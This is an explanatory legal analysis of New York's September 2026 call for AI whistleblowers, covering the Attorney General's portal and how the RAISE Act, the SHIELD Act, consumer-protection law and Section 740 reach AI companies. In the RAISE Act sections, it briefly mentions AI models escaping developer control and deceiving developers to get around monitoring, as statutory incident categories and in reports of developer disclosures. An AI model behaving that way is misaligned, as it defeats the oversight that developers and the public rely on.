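# What the New York Attorney General's September 2026 Call for AI Whistleblowers Means for AI Companies' Compliance

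## What the Attorney General asked AI workers to report

On September 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James published an alert urging people who work on artificial intelligence to tell her office about unsafe or illegal practices in how companies develop it. They can report through an online portal, confidentially or anonymously. The alert has no legal force of its own, so it does not require workers to report anything or companies to file, disclose or change anything. It matters to AI companies because the office that collects these reports can also investigate and sue. From January 1, 2027, the office will also be able to enforce a new law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which covers developers of the most powerful models.

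New York's attorney general is the state's elected chief lawyer, who defends the state in court and brings civil cases on the public's behalf against businesses that break the law. Most of those cases have nothing to do with AI. For example, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) describes settlements that required gym and fitness operators to give refunds, pay penalties and change their policies. Attorneys general across the country have recently used the same powers in AI cases. *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Benesch, ranks them ahead of federal regulators as enforcers in this field and notes that they rely mostly on existing consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws. A company can therefore face an AI case in a state that has no AI statute.

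The National Whistleblower Center defines a whistleblower as an employee, contractor or other insider who reports an organization's wrongdoing to the authorities, to management or to the public. The law firm Peters Brovner quotes this definition in *Can You Stay Anonymous as a Whistleblower?* Wrongdoing includes dangers to public health as well as fraud and crime, and an engineer who takes a concern to a supervisor is already a whistleblower, even without contacting the government. The definition also includes the claim that the law protects all whistleblowers from retaliation, which overstates the protection. Protection depends on the statute. Most private-sector workers in New York rely on Section 740 of the Labor Law, and not every report meets its conditions.

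### The invitation and its limits

James addressed the alert to employees and others with information about possible violations. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the fullest news account, the guidance applies to any worker with relevant inside knowledge. Job title does not matter, so a contractor who tests models or a security engineer at a vendor could report, as could a research scientist. James framed the concern as risk to New Yorkers. Workers do not need to determine before filing whether New York law covers their employer.

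The office wants to hear about companies' conduct in developing AI products, including acts that may violate state or federal law. News accounts differ slightly on the scope of the request. *New York Attorney General Urges AI Whistleblowers to Come Forward*, a Bloomberg report by Fearn (2026), describes the subject as activity that workers think is dangerous or illegal. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*, by the Albany newsletter writer Clark (2026), describes it more narrowly, as complaints about companies that may be skirting state law.

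Workers can report dangerous conduct even if it is legal, but the Attorney General needs a legal violation to win a case. Suppose a worker believes that a lab cut a planned month of safety testing to a week to meet a launch date. That may be reckless and still break no law. If the lab had told customers that it completed the full month, however, the worker's report would also contain evidence of possible deception. A lawyer who compares the report with the lab's marketing material could therefore see a legal problem in what the company considered purely a safety dispute.

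According to FingerLakes1.com, the laws James cited included the RAISE Act, which her office helped draft; the SHIELD Act, New York's data-security law; and a wider civil authority over privacy, hacking and fraud that can extend to federal laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hacking law can apply to AI development because developers now test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. An agent that enters someone else's network during a test raises much the same legal questions as a person who does.

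James named no company in the alert and announced no investigation, so developers have no reason to read it as an accusation. The alert also doesn't change what companies must report. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, developers of frontier models will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as Fearn notes. The portal is for voluntary reports by individuals, which go to the Attorney General. If a developer decides an event is too minor to report, one of its engineers may disagree and may already have reported it to the Attorney General's office, which can sue over the omission. That office has since staffed a dedicated AI enforcement team, the ASSET Unit, which James announced on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

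### How the portal works

James's office opened the whistleblower portal on October 2, 2019, nearly seven years before the alert (Orrick, *New York launches online whistleblower submission system*, 2019). At the time, the office described itself as the first government agency in the United States to let whistleblowers send documents and exchange messages electronically without their identities being traceable.

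Maimin and McGee (2019), in *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*, a note by two lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler, reported that the office welcomed every complaint but saw a special need for them where a business's operations were "opaque". It cited its 2018 report on virtual currency markets and its investigations into data breaches and privacy violations that companies had not disclosed. AI development fits this description. Outsiders see the finished model and whatever the developer chooses to publish about it, but not the training runs, failed tests and internal arguments.

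To make a report, a worker first downloads the Tor browser, free software that passes internet traffic through a chain of relays to hide the connection's origin from the site being visited. The worker then uses it to open a separate address given on the Attorney General's website. There, as Constantine Cannon's *New York Poised to Become One of Most Whistleblower-Friendly Places* explains, the worker fills in a form describing the misconduct and can upload files. The system then issues a unique code. According to Maimin and McGee, the worker uses this code to refer back to the complaint and can exchange messages with the office while remaining anonymous.

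The alert offers both confidential and anonymous reporting. In a confidential report, the office knows who is writing and agrees to keep the name to itself. In an anonymous report, it never learns the name. *New York Attorney General Calls for Crypto Whistleblowers to Come Forward* (Schweller, 2022) quoted a promise from the portal's own page: "We take special care to protect whistleblowers." That promise covers how the office handles information, but Tor hides only the connection, not the contents of a file. A memo that went to six people could put all six under suspicion, whoever uploaded it, and a case that goes to trial may need a witness who will testify openly.

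Under this design, a company may not learn of a report until the office contacts it, if it learns of the report at all. By then, the office may already have internal documents and have put several rounds of questions to someone who understands them. There is also no obvious way to gauge how often workers use the portal. Maimin and McGee noted that, at the launch, the office did not disclose whether it would track or publish any rise in complaints.

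James has called on a single industry's workers before. On August 1, 2022, after a crash in cryptocurrency prices, she issued an investor alert that asked customers who felt deceived to contact her office and encouraged workers at crypto companies to file whistleblower complaints. According to Schweller's report, the office relied on the same portal and the same appeal to insiders. The crypto alert followed large investor losses, whereas the AI alert came more than three months before the state's main AI safety statute takes effect.

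### Whether a reporter can expect payment

A worker who files through the portal cannot count on a reward. Neither FingerLakes1.com nor Fearn mentions one. In the United States, whistleblower payments come from particular statutes, each with its own conditions, and a report about unsafe model development will usually not qualify.

The New York State and New York City False Claims Acts are the nearest local examples. Both provide rewards when the government recovers money from those who committed fraud, according to Constantine Cannon. Such a law might cover an AI company that used made-up security tests to sell a chatbot to a state agency, but probably not one that took reckless risks with a model it never sold to the government.

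Workers may also be able to seek awards from federal programs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, pay between 10 and 30 percent of the money they collect when someone voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful enforcement action. Schweller set out those terms for crypto workers, who had to contact the federal programs to qualify. Cohen Milstein's *Whistleblower Alert Cracking Down on AI Powered Fraud* says that insiders who know of false statements to the market or the government about AI products may, in certain circumstances, earn an award. The firm represents whistleblowers and was advertising for clients, so it is significant that it said only that they "may" earn one. Still, a worker with evidence of misleading claims to investors has a financial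 reason to go to the SEC as well as, or instead of, the New York Attorney General.

New York City may add an incentive of its own. In October, Izaguirre (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that the City Council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a portion of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law.

### The warnings around the alert

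For at least two years, AI workers had been asking for a safe way to speak up. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report violations and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. One signatory, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press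 coverage.

James's alert partly addresses that complaint by giving workers somewhere to report a safety concern even when they cannot name the law at issue. It does not release anyone from a contract or broaden the legal protection that the letter criticized as too narrow.

The alert came about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over safety concerns. By Fearn's account, Coxon said that AI's own developers think the technology might "kill us all" before 2030. Within days of his resignation, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, agreed that development needed to slow down, as did Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed troubling behavior by their systems. The Trump administration was rejecting calls for federal regulation, Fearn reported, which left the states as the most likely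 source of new rules. The timing suggests that James was responding to these events, though she did not single out any company.

At a New York City Council hearing on October 5, recently departed employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that the companies had a reckless culture and were racing to build technology they did not know how to control. Coxon testified that on the current path humans would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta replied that safety was their priority. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked each of them to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI declined, saying that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as a 20 percent chance, and that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that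 people could keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

Izaguirre reports that the former employees' testimony concerned culture and long-run danger. An enforcement lawyer needs a more specific allegation, that a particular company broke a particular statute on a particular date. Most of the people best placed to supply such details still work at the companies, where they have colleagues, documents and confidentiality agreements. They can use the portal to report without resigning first.

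### What law firms had already advised

Lawyers were telling companies to prepare for AI whistleblowers well before September. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a March update of guidance first issued in 2024, cites SEC scrutiny of what companies tell investors about AI, Justice Department incentives for people to report quickly outside the company, and retaliation claims under state law. Debevoise advises companies to strengthen their AI governance, confirm they can substantiate their claims about their AI, and train staff on whistleblower protections. It also recommends fast, well-documented internal investigations, partly so that a company can decide in time whether to self-report. In June, Benesch added that several attorneys general may pursue the same company together, and recommended governance that can withstand scrutiny from more than one state.

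None of this is a legal requirement, and both documents predate the alert, but the advice still holds up reasonably well. Debevoise's point about speed has, if anything, become more pressing, because the Attorney General now invites reports from engineers who might otherwise wait weeks for an answer to an internal complaint.

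## How to tell whether New York law reaches a company

Each New York law has its own test for whether it applies to an AI company. Coverage under the RAISE Act depends on where a developer builds, offers or runs its model, and on how much computing went into it. The SHIELD Act's coverage depends on whose data the company holds. The reach of the state's fraud and consumer protection powers depends mainly on where the deception takes place. Coverage under Section 740, which workers enforce themselves, probably depends on where the worker works or feels the harm. A company can be covered by one of these laws but not the other three, and coverage can differ by model, customer or employee.

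Because the portal is open to any insider, an engineer in Seattle could report a company in Texas. To act on that report, the Attorney General would need a law that applies to the conduct and a court with power over the company, called personal jurisdiction. Whether a court has that power is a separate question from whether the law applies.

### The RAISE Act

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...", according to the bill text published by the New York State Senate. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would take 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days to perform that many.

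The count includes fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore exceeded the threshold, although neither stage would alone. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model.

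A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner. A lab that earns $30 million a year is therefore large if its parent earns $2 billion. The Act's text does not limit the count to AI revenue or to sales in New York. When the Act takes effect, the relevant year will be 2026.

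Earlier proposals would have defined large developers by computing costs above $100 million, according to a note on the Act by the law firm Mintz (2026). Dropping that test helps a lab that spends heavily on training but sells little. Such a lab is still a frontier developer and must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but the heaviest duties and the civil penalties apply only to large developers, according to Davis Polk, another law firm.

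The geographic test is less clear. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Selling access to a business in Rochester qualifies, but giving a testing firm in Manhattan access mainly to evaluate the model does not. The Act doesn't define "developed" or "operating", and it sets no minimum for "in part". A training run in an upstate data center is surely development in New York. On a literal reading, writing code in Brooklyn for a training run in Iowa probably is too. It is harder to say whether a model operates where its servers are, where its user is, or both. The office that administers the Act could answer these questions through its power to adopt rules.

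Mintz notes that the Act also covers frontier models that a company uses only internally. But the geographic test applies to models, not companies. A lab could argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Act if staff train and use it entirely in California. That argument is much weaker if anyone in the New York office has access to it.

The Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed research computing project. The text does not exempt a company for sponsoring university research.

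### The SHIELD Act

The SHIELD Act has the simplest test. The statute, as published by the New York State Senate, applies to any person or business that owns or licenses computerized data containing the private information of even one New York resident. The company needs no office, employee or minimum revenue in the state.

Private information is narrower than personal data. A name alone does not qualify, but a name with a Social Security number does, and so does an email address with the password to an online account. An AI company that stores customers' logins or its own employees' payroll records may hold private information even if it has never trained a model on those records. Chat logs need closer review because users paste in bank details and identity numbers that the company never asked for.

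The statute applies to small businesses but holds them to a standard suited to their size. A business counts as small if it has fewer than 50 employees, less than $3 million in gross revenue in each of the last three fiscal years, or less than $5 million in total assets. Because the statute joins these conditions with "or", an AI startup with 40 employees and $200 million in the bank still counts as small.

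The related duty to notify people of a data breach likewise covers any New York resident whose private information an intruder took or probably took. The company must notify them within 30 days of discovering the breach. A company that does not know which of its users live in New York will struggle to meet that deadline.

### Fraud and consumer protection powers

The two main statutes are section 349 of the General Business Law and section 63(12) of the Executive Law. Section 349 prohibits deceptive business practices and, since February 17, 2026, unfair and abusive ones as well. Section 63(12) lets the Attorney General sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Neither has a size threshold, so whether they reach a company depends on location.

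In the leading case, *Goshen v. Mutual Life Insurance* (2002), the state's highest court held that the consumer must be deceived in New York. Devising a scheme there is not enough. The test does not depend on where the consumer lives, so a New Jersey resident who is in New York when a company misleads them can qualify.

The New York Appellate Division held the Attorney General to the same rule in *Matter of People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2025). James had sued the satellite radio company, which is based in New York, for making subscriptions hard to cancel. Customers in other states had dealt with representatives in the Philippines. Her office argued that New York law still covered those customers because the company had designed the cancellation process in New York and supervised the representatives from there. The court disagreed and held that the rule also applies to claims under section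 63(12).

Older decisions interpreted the Attorney General's authority more broadly. *People of the State of New York v. Telehublink Corporation*, a 2003 ruling available on FindLaw, involved a Delaware company with headquarters in Massachusetts and call centers in Montreal. Its telemarketers promised people credit cards for an advance fee of about $220 but delivered coupons and application forms. The company's link to New York was a mailing address it used for correspondence about the scheme. The court held that this was enough for the Attorney General to seek relief for victims who lived outside the state. A case summary from the National Association of Attorneys General describes a 2008 decision against the tax preparer H&R Block that also let the office sue on behalf of out-of-state victims, citing New York's interest in an honest marketplace.

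*Telehublink* and *Sirius XM* are compatible if the test is whether part of the deceptive transaction itself passed through New York. Telehublink's mail passed through the state, but Sirius XM's calls with out-of-state customers did not.

The legislature has since amended section 349. The version that took effect in February, published in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), allows the Attorney General to sue anyone doing business in New York, "whether or not the person is without the state". It also allows suits against a person within the state over business conducted elsewhere. The legislature seems to have added that second power in response to the argument that Sirius XM won. Amendments signed in March repealed other parts of the new law, but the list of repeals in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8811* (2026) does not include this provision.

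It is uncertain whether the new wording overrides *Goshen*. The opening sentence of section 349 still refers to business "in this state", so a defendant can argue that the legislature changed whom the Attorney General may sue but not which acts are unlawful. The law firm Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* says only that the new language "purportedly" authorizes these cross-border suits. The legislature did not change section 63(12), so the *Sirius XM* limit on the Attorney General's power under that section stands unless a higher court removes it.

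A higher court, the New York Court of Appeals, may do so. The Appellate Division gave permission to appeal on May 14, 2026, and *Court of Appeals New Filings* (2026) lists the question of out-of-state consumers among the issues. Briefing alone takes about four months under the court's normal schedule. A company should check for a decision before it relies on *Sirius XM*.

If an AI lab publishes a false claim about its safety testing and a customer in Queens reads it and subscribes, the deception happened in New York, wherever the lab is. If a New York lab misleads a customer in Ohio, *Sirius XM* protects the lab, but the new section 349 may not.

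The March amendments also kept the rule that conduct must be "consumer-oriented" to violate section 349, which usually excludes a privately negotiated contract between two businesses. Section 63(12) has no such requirement, so a lab that sells only to large companies may still be within the Attorney General's reach. Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026) advises companies that operate in New York or target consumers there to consider reviewing their business practices, including their use of AI and algorithms.

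### Section 740

Section 740 covers employers with as few as one employee, according to the text published by FindLaw. It defines "employee" to include former employees and individual contractors who are not themselves employers, so a company is unlikely to avoid the law by describing its New York staff as freelancers.

The statute does not specify where the worker must be. It lets a worker sue in the county where the retaliation occurred, where the worker lives or where the employer has its principal place of business. That rule covers where to file a lawsuit, and it does not necessarily give a worker in Oregon a claim against a company based in Manhattan.

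Lawyers have to reason from related laws. In *Rodriguez v. KGA* (2017), available from Justia, a New York appellate court rejected wage claims for work done entirely outside the state because the Labor Law's wage provisions do not expressly apply there. Section 740 is part of the same Labor Law and also does not expressly apply outside the state. In *Rosen v Zionist Organization of America* (2024), a New York court similarly held that a worker could not use New Jersey's whistleblower law without alleging work in New Jersey.

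A second possible approach is the impact test from discrimination law, under which a court looks at where the worker felt the effect of the employer's act. A law firm's blog page, *Posts tagged out-of-state*, describes a federal ruling by Judge Edgardo Ramos that applied this test to remote work. On that reading, New York's discrimination laws protect people who live or work in the state, wherever the employer is. The New York State Bar Association's *How Antidiscrimination Laws Apply to Employees Who Work Remotely* discusses a later decision that extended protection to some non-residents seeking jobs in New York. The court limited this protection to jobs that require physical presence in New York and excluded remote positions based in the state.

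Both approaches protect someone who lives and works in New York, but neither clearly protects someone who lives and works in Colorado for a Manhattan team, even if someone in Manhattan decided to fire them. A New Jersey commuter who spends two days a week in a New York office has a good argument for coverage, because they don't work exclusively outside the state. These are analogies, and a court could read Section 740 differently. A cautious company would treat any worker with regular duties in New York as covered.

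### When a New York court can hear the case

A New York court can hear any kind of claim against a company that is incorporated in New York or has its headquarters there. For other companies, even those with a branch office in New York, the claim generally has to arise from something the company did in the state or aimed at the state.

Section 302 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules lists the links to New York that let its courts hear a case against an out-of-state company. One is transacting business in New York or contracting to supply goods or services there. A single deliberate transaction can be enough if the claim arises from it. Another is a wrongful act elsewhere that injures someone in New York, if the company should have expected consequences there and earns substantial revenue from interstate or international trade. The federal Constitution also requires that hearing the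 case in New York be fair to the company. Under these rules, selling a subscription to a New Yorker is a much stronger link than running a website that New Yorkers can merely open.

A court with jurisdiction over one claim against a company does not necessarily have jurisdiction over similar claims. In *Provencher v. Bimbo Foods Bakeries*, a group wage lawsuit, the federal appeals court covering New York found no personal jurisdiction over the out-of-state claims, according to a digest from the legal publisher ALM. An AI company that has to answer a New York employee's lawsuit may still be able to exclude claims by colleagues in other states.

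A company that contests jurisdiction also needs evidence. Mealey's *New York Appeals Court Reverses Summary Judgment In Jurisdiction Case* (2026) reports that an appellate court ruled in April that the defendant who moved for summary judgment (a decision without trial), not the plaintiff, had the initial burden on jurisdiction. Records of where its customers and staff are would help a company meet that burden.

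### A checklist of connections to New York

A company can collect the relevant facts in seven steps. It should record a date for each answer, because the answers change.

1. Offices. List every office, laboratory and data center in New York, and note whether staff there train models, use unreleased ones or only sell. A large frontier developer will also have to list its New York offices in the disclosure statement that it files with the state.
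2. Staff and remote workers. Find out where people actually work, including contractors and anyone who has moved since being hired. Payroll and tax records are usually more reliable than the organization chart.
3. Users. Count paying and free users in New York, and identify the advertisements, safety claims and terms that they saw.
4. Data. Search customer, employee and training data for New York residents' private information. Include job applications and old backups.
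5. Model access. For each model, record the total computing used in training, who can reach it from New York, and whether access is for use or only for evaluation.
6. Contracts. Look for customers, resellers and suppliers in New York. A contract with a reseller in another state may still put a model in front of New York users.
7. Revenue. Add the gross revenue of all affiliates for the last calendar year, and repeat the sum each January and after any acquisition.

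A contract clause that selects California or Delaware law governs disputes between the parties to the contract. The Attorney General is not a party, so the clause does not replace these steps.

### Four companies worked through the tests

The four companies below are hypothetical. "Probably" marks a conclusion that rests on untested wording or on an analogy.

| Company | RAISE Act | SHIELD Act | Fraud and consumer protection | Section 740 | Jurisdiction of New York courts |
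|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California lab above both thresholds, with a Manhattan office | Yes, for models offered or worked on in New York | Yes | Yes for deception in New York; disputed elsewhere | Yes for Manhattan staff; probably not for California staff | Yes, for claims tied to its New York activity |
| Startup with New York users and no staff there | No, if it has trained no frontier model | Yes, if it stores private information | Yes, for deception of New York users | Probably not | Probably, if it sells to New Yorkers |
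| Company with one remote engineer in Buffalo | No, unless it develops a frontier model | Yes, through payroll data | Probably not | Probably | Probably, for the engineer's own claim |
| Business that builds on another company's model | Probably not | Yes, if it holds New Yorkers' private information | Yes, for deceptive claims to New York customers | Probably, for workers in New York | Depends on its own New York business |

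The California lab is a realistic example, since the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) names Amazon, Google and OpenAI among the companies opening new offices in the city. If the lab sells access to its model in New York, it deploys the model there, and the RAISE Act would cover the lab even without the office. The office matters for unreleased models, because a researcher in Manhattan who helps to train or test one may bring it under the Act. Section 740 also protects the employees who work in the office. A colleague in San Francisco who makes a report to James probably has to look elsewhere for protection, perhaps to California's frontier AI law.

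Under the new section 349, the Attorney General could also argue that having a Manhattan office puts the lab "within the state", and that she can therefore sue over statements made to customers anywhere in the country. The lab would reply that its home is California and that *Goshen* still applies.

The hypothetical startup has 40 employees in Texas, a writing assistant built on its own small model, and 5,000 paying users in New York. The model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the RAISE Act does not apply however many New Yorkers use it. The SHIELD Act does apply, with its standard for small businesses, because the startup stores email addresses and passwords. If the startup's website falsely promises that it never trains on customers' text, a New York subscriber who relied on the promise was deceived in New York, and the sale gives the state's courts a link to the company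 for jurisdiction. Section 740 should not matter until the startup engages someone in the state, but even one freelance tester in Queens could be enough.

The company with the Buffalo engineer sells factory software from Ohio and has no New York customers. Section 740 probably still protects the engineer, who lives and works in New York, because a company needs only one employee to count as an employer under that law. The company also keeps the engineer's Social Security number for payroll, and the SHIELD Act treats that number as private information. Consumer protection law is unlikely to apply, because no customer was deceived in New York. New York courts likely have jurisdiction over a retaliation claim if the company recruited the engineer to work from Buffalo, but this is less certain if the engineer moved there for personal reasons and the company allowed it.

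If the Ohio company is training a frontier model, however, the engineer's code could mean that the company develops the model "in part" in New York. Nothing in the Act excludes such a small contribution, although a court might hesitate to apply the whole statute because of one home office. An engineer who works only on the payroll system would not raise this problem.

If a business builds on another company's model, its status under the law depends on what it does to that model. A business that only sends prompts to the supplier's system and displays the answers has trained nothing, so it is not a frontier developer. The supplier deploys its model in New York when it gives a New York business access.

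It is harder to tell whether the law reaches a business that fine-tunes a supplier's model. Suppose the supplier used 3 × 10^26 operations and the business adds 10^23 of its own, about 0.03 percent as much. The Act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the modified model appears to be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the better reading, the business must itself use more than 10^26 operations, a thousand times what it used here. The opposite reading has some support, however, because the definition refers back to the rule that combines the two stages. That reading would matter most to a big company such as a bank or retailer, whose ordinary revenue would immediately make it a large frontier developer. Such a company should keep records of the computing it uses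 for fine-tuning and watch for rules from the state.

The other laws apply to this business as they would to any other. It is still responsible for the private information it collects from New York customers and for what it tells them, even if it copied a safety claim from the supplier's brochure. Section 740 probably protects its employees in New York, regardless of who trained the model.

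## Which laws a report could lead the Attorney General to enforce

A worker's report can lead to a case only if the conduct it describes may violate a law that the Attorney General can enforce. In the last weeks of 2026, the laws that could apply are New York's data security, fraud and consumer protection laws, plus an early law on AI companions. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does a law on chatbots that talk to children, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28. None of these laws bans unsafe AI development in general.

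### Why unsafe conduct is not always illegal

The RAISE Act comes closest to such a ban, but it is mainly a disclosure law. It requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework. The Act's final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover in detail, but the developer chooses the tests, danger thresholds and safeguards.

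Suppose two large labs each release a model without outside testing. The first lab said in its framework that it would get an outside test before every release, while the second said it would use outside testers when its staff saw a need. Only the first lab has clearly broken the Act, although the danger to the public may be the same.

The Act's definitions are also narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical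 advice falls outside this definition, even if the total harm is large.

Critical safety incidents have similar limits. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An engineer who reports an alarming near miss may therefore be describing something the lab had no duty to report.

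### How the RAISE Act reached its final form

The legislature passed the Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on December 19 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a note by the law firm DWT, quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The second chamber passed the amendments on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

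The amendments replaced the Act's whole text with one much closer to California's frontier AI law, though without whistleblower protections. They also moved the effective date from 90 days after enactment to January 1, 2027, and lowered the penalties. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), a page in a free legal database, shows the superseded text, so the maximum penalty of $10 million it lists is out of date.

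DWT thinks the Act could be a prime target of President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers should plan to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### The RAISE Act's duties and the evidence of a breach

| Duty | Who has it | Inside information that could prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
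| Publish a framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Test records showing that staff skipped a promised step |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk findings | Test results that the published summary omits |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Logs and messages showing what staff knew and when |
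| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | An assessment that the company never summarized |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Drafts or emails that contradict the public statement |
| Make no such statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Audit findings that contradict the public statement |
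| Register with the state and pay a share of its costs | Large frontier developers | Ownership records or a list of New York offices |

An insider's evidence will probably matter most for the framework, because the Act makes the company's own promises legally binding. The lab described earlier, which cut a month of safety testing to a week, broke the Act if its framework promises a month, even if a week was enough to find every flaw.

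A lab can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A lab might shorten the testing period on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. It would argue that it followed the framework in force at the time of release. An employee could undermine that defense by showing that managers approved the change only after the release.

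A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. The report must include basic information, such as the release date, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card (the technical document that many labs already publish with a model) meets the requirement if it contains all this information.

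A lab does not need a transparency report for a model it never deploys. Its framework must still cover risks from internal use, and it must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of those risks. Taken literally, that wording requires no summary from a lab that made no assessment. But the framework must describe how the lab assesses internal risks, so a lab that skipped the assessment would probably be violating its own framework.

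Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A worker who has seen both versions can report whether a redaction covers a trade secret or something else, such as a failed test.

Evidence about an incident will often concern when the developer learned of it. The normal 72-hour reporting limit starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that risk. Chat messages sent soon after the incident may therefore be more useful evidence than a formal report written later.

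### False statements about catastrophic risk

Law firms' summaries differ on whether the Attorney General can sue over a false statement about catastrophic risk. Davis Polk writes that the Act does not provide for enforcing its ban on such statements against frontier developers. The only false statements that Pozza and colleagues list among the violations that carry penalties are those about the framework. DWT lists penalties among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers, which suggests that smaller developers face them too.

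The statute's penalty section, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), lets the Attorney General sue when a large frontier developer makes a statement that violates subdivision four of section 1421. That subdivision contains both the ban on statements about catastrophic risk and the ban on statements about the framework. The first ban applies to every "frontier developer", which by definition includes large frontier developers.

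The Attorney General can therefore sue a large frontier developer over a false statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on such statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but she cannot seek the Act's penalties from them. Davis Polk's sentence is correct if it refers only to smaller developers.

A statement does not violate either ban if the developer both made it in good faith and was reasonable in making it under the circumstances. Suppose a large lab announces that outside experts found no serious risk of its model helping to build a biological weapon, when the experts had asked for three more weeks to finish. An executive who never saw their request may have acted in good faith, but the announcement is harder to call reasonable if nobody checked with the team that received the request. An insider could upload a document like this request to the portal.

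### What RAISE violations can cost

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A court sets the amount according to severity. Penalties for three proved violations are capped at $7 million, which is about 1.4 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

This sum is correct only if a court would treat the second and third violations as "subsequent" even if the office proved all three in one case. The Act does not define the term, and a developer could argue that a violation is subsequent only if it follows an earlier judgment. The Act also does not specify whether the same false sentence in a blog post, a system card and a speech counts as one violation or three.

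Private individuals cannot sue under the RAISE Act. Its penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, so it does not by itself let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a release. To seek a court order, she would probably use section 63(12) of the Executive Law and argue that the violations amount to repeated illegality. Some New York statutes expressly link their violations to that section, including one in an unrelated part of the General Business Law, shown on the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* page. The RAISE Act has no such link, but it preserves remedies under existing law. A developer would reply that the legislature deliberately limited the penalties, and no court has decided the question.

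### How DIGIT and the Attorney General divide the work

The Department of Financial Services administers the Act through its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). According to EconoTimes, DIGIT has opened registration, and large frontier developers must register by January 1. DIGIT also receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, and can write rules to implement the Act.

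DIGIT handles the penalties for registration failures. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets it charge a company, after notice and a hearing, $1,000 for each day the company fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. DIGIT can also collect an amount equal to any unpaid assessments, which are the company's share of the cost of running the program. A developer that registers on January 31, 30 days late, could owe $30,000 plus any unpaid assessments.

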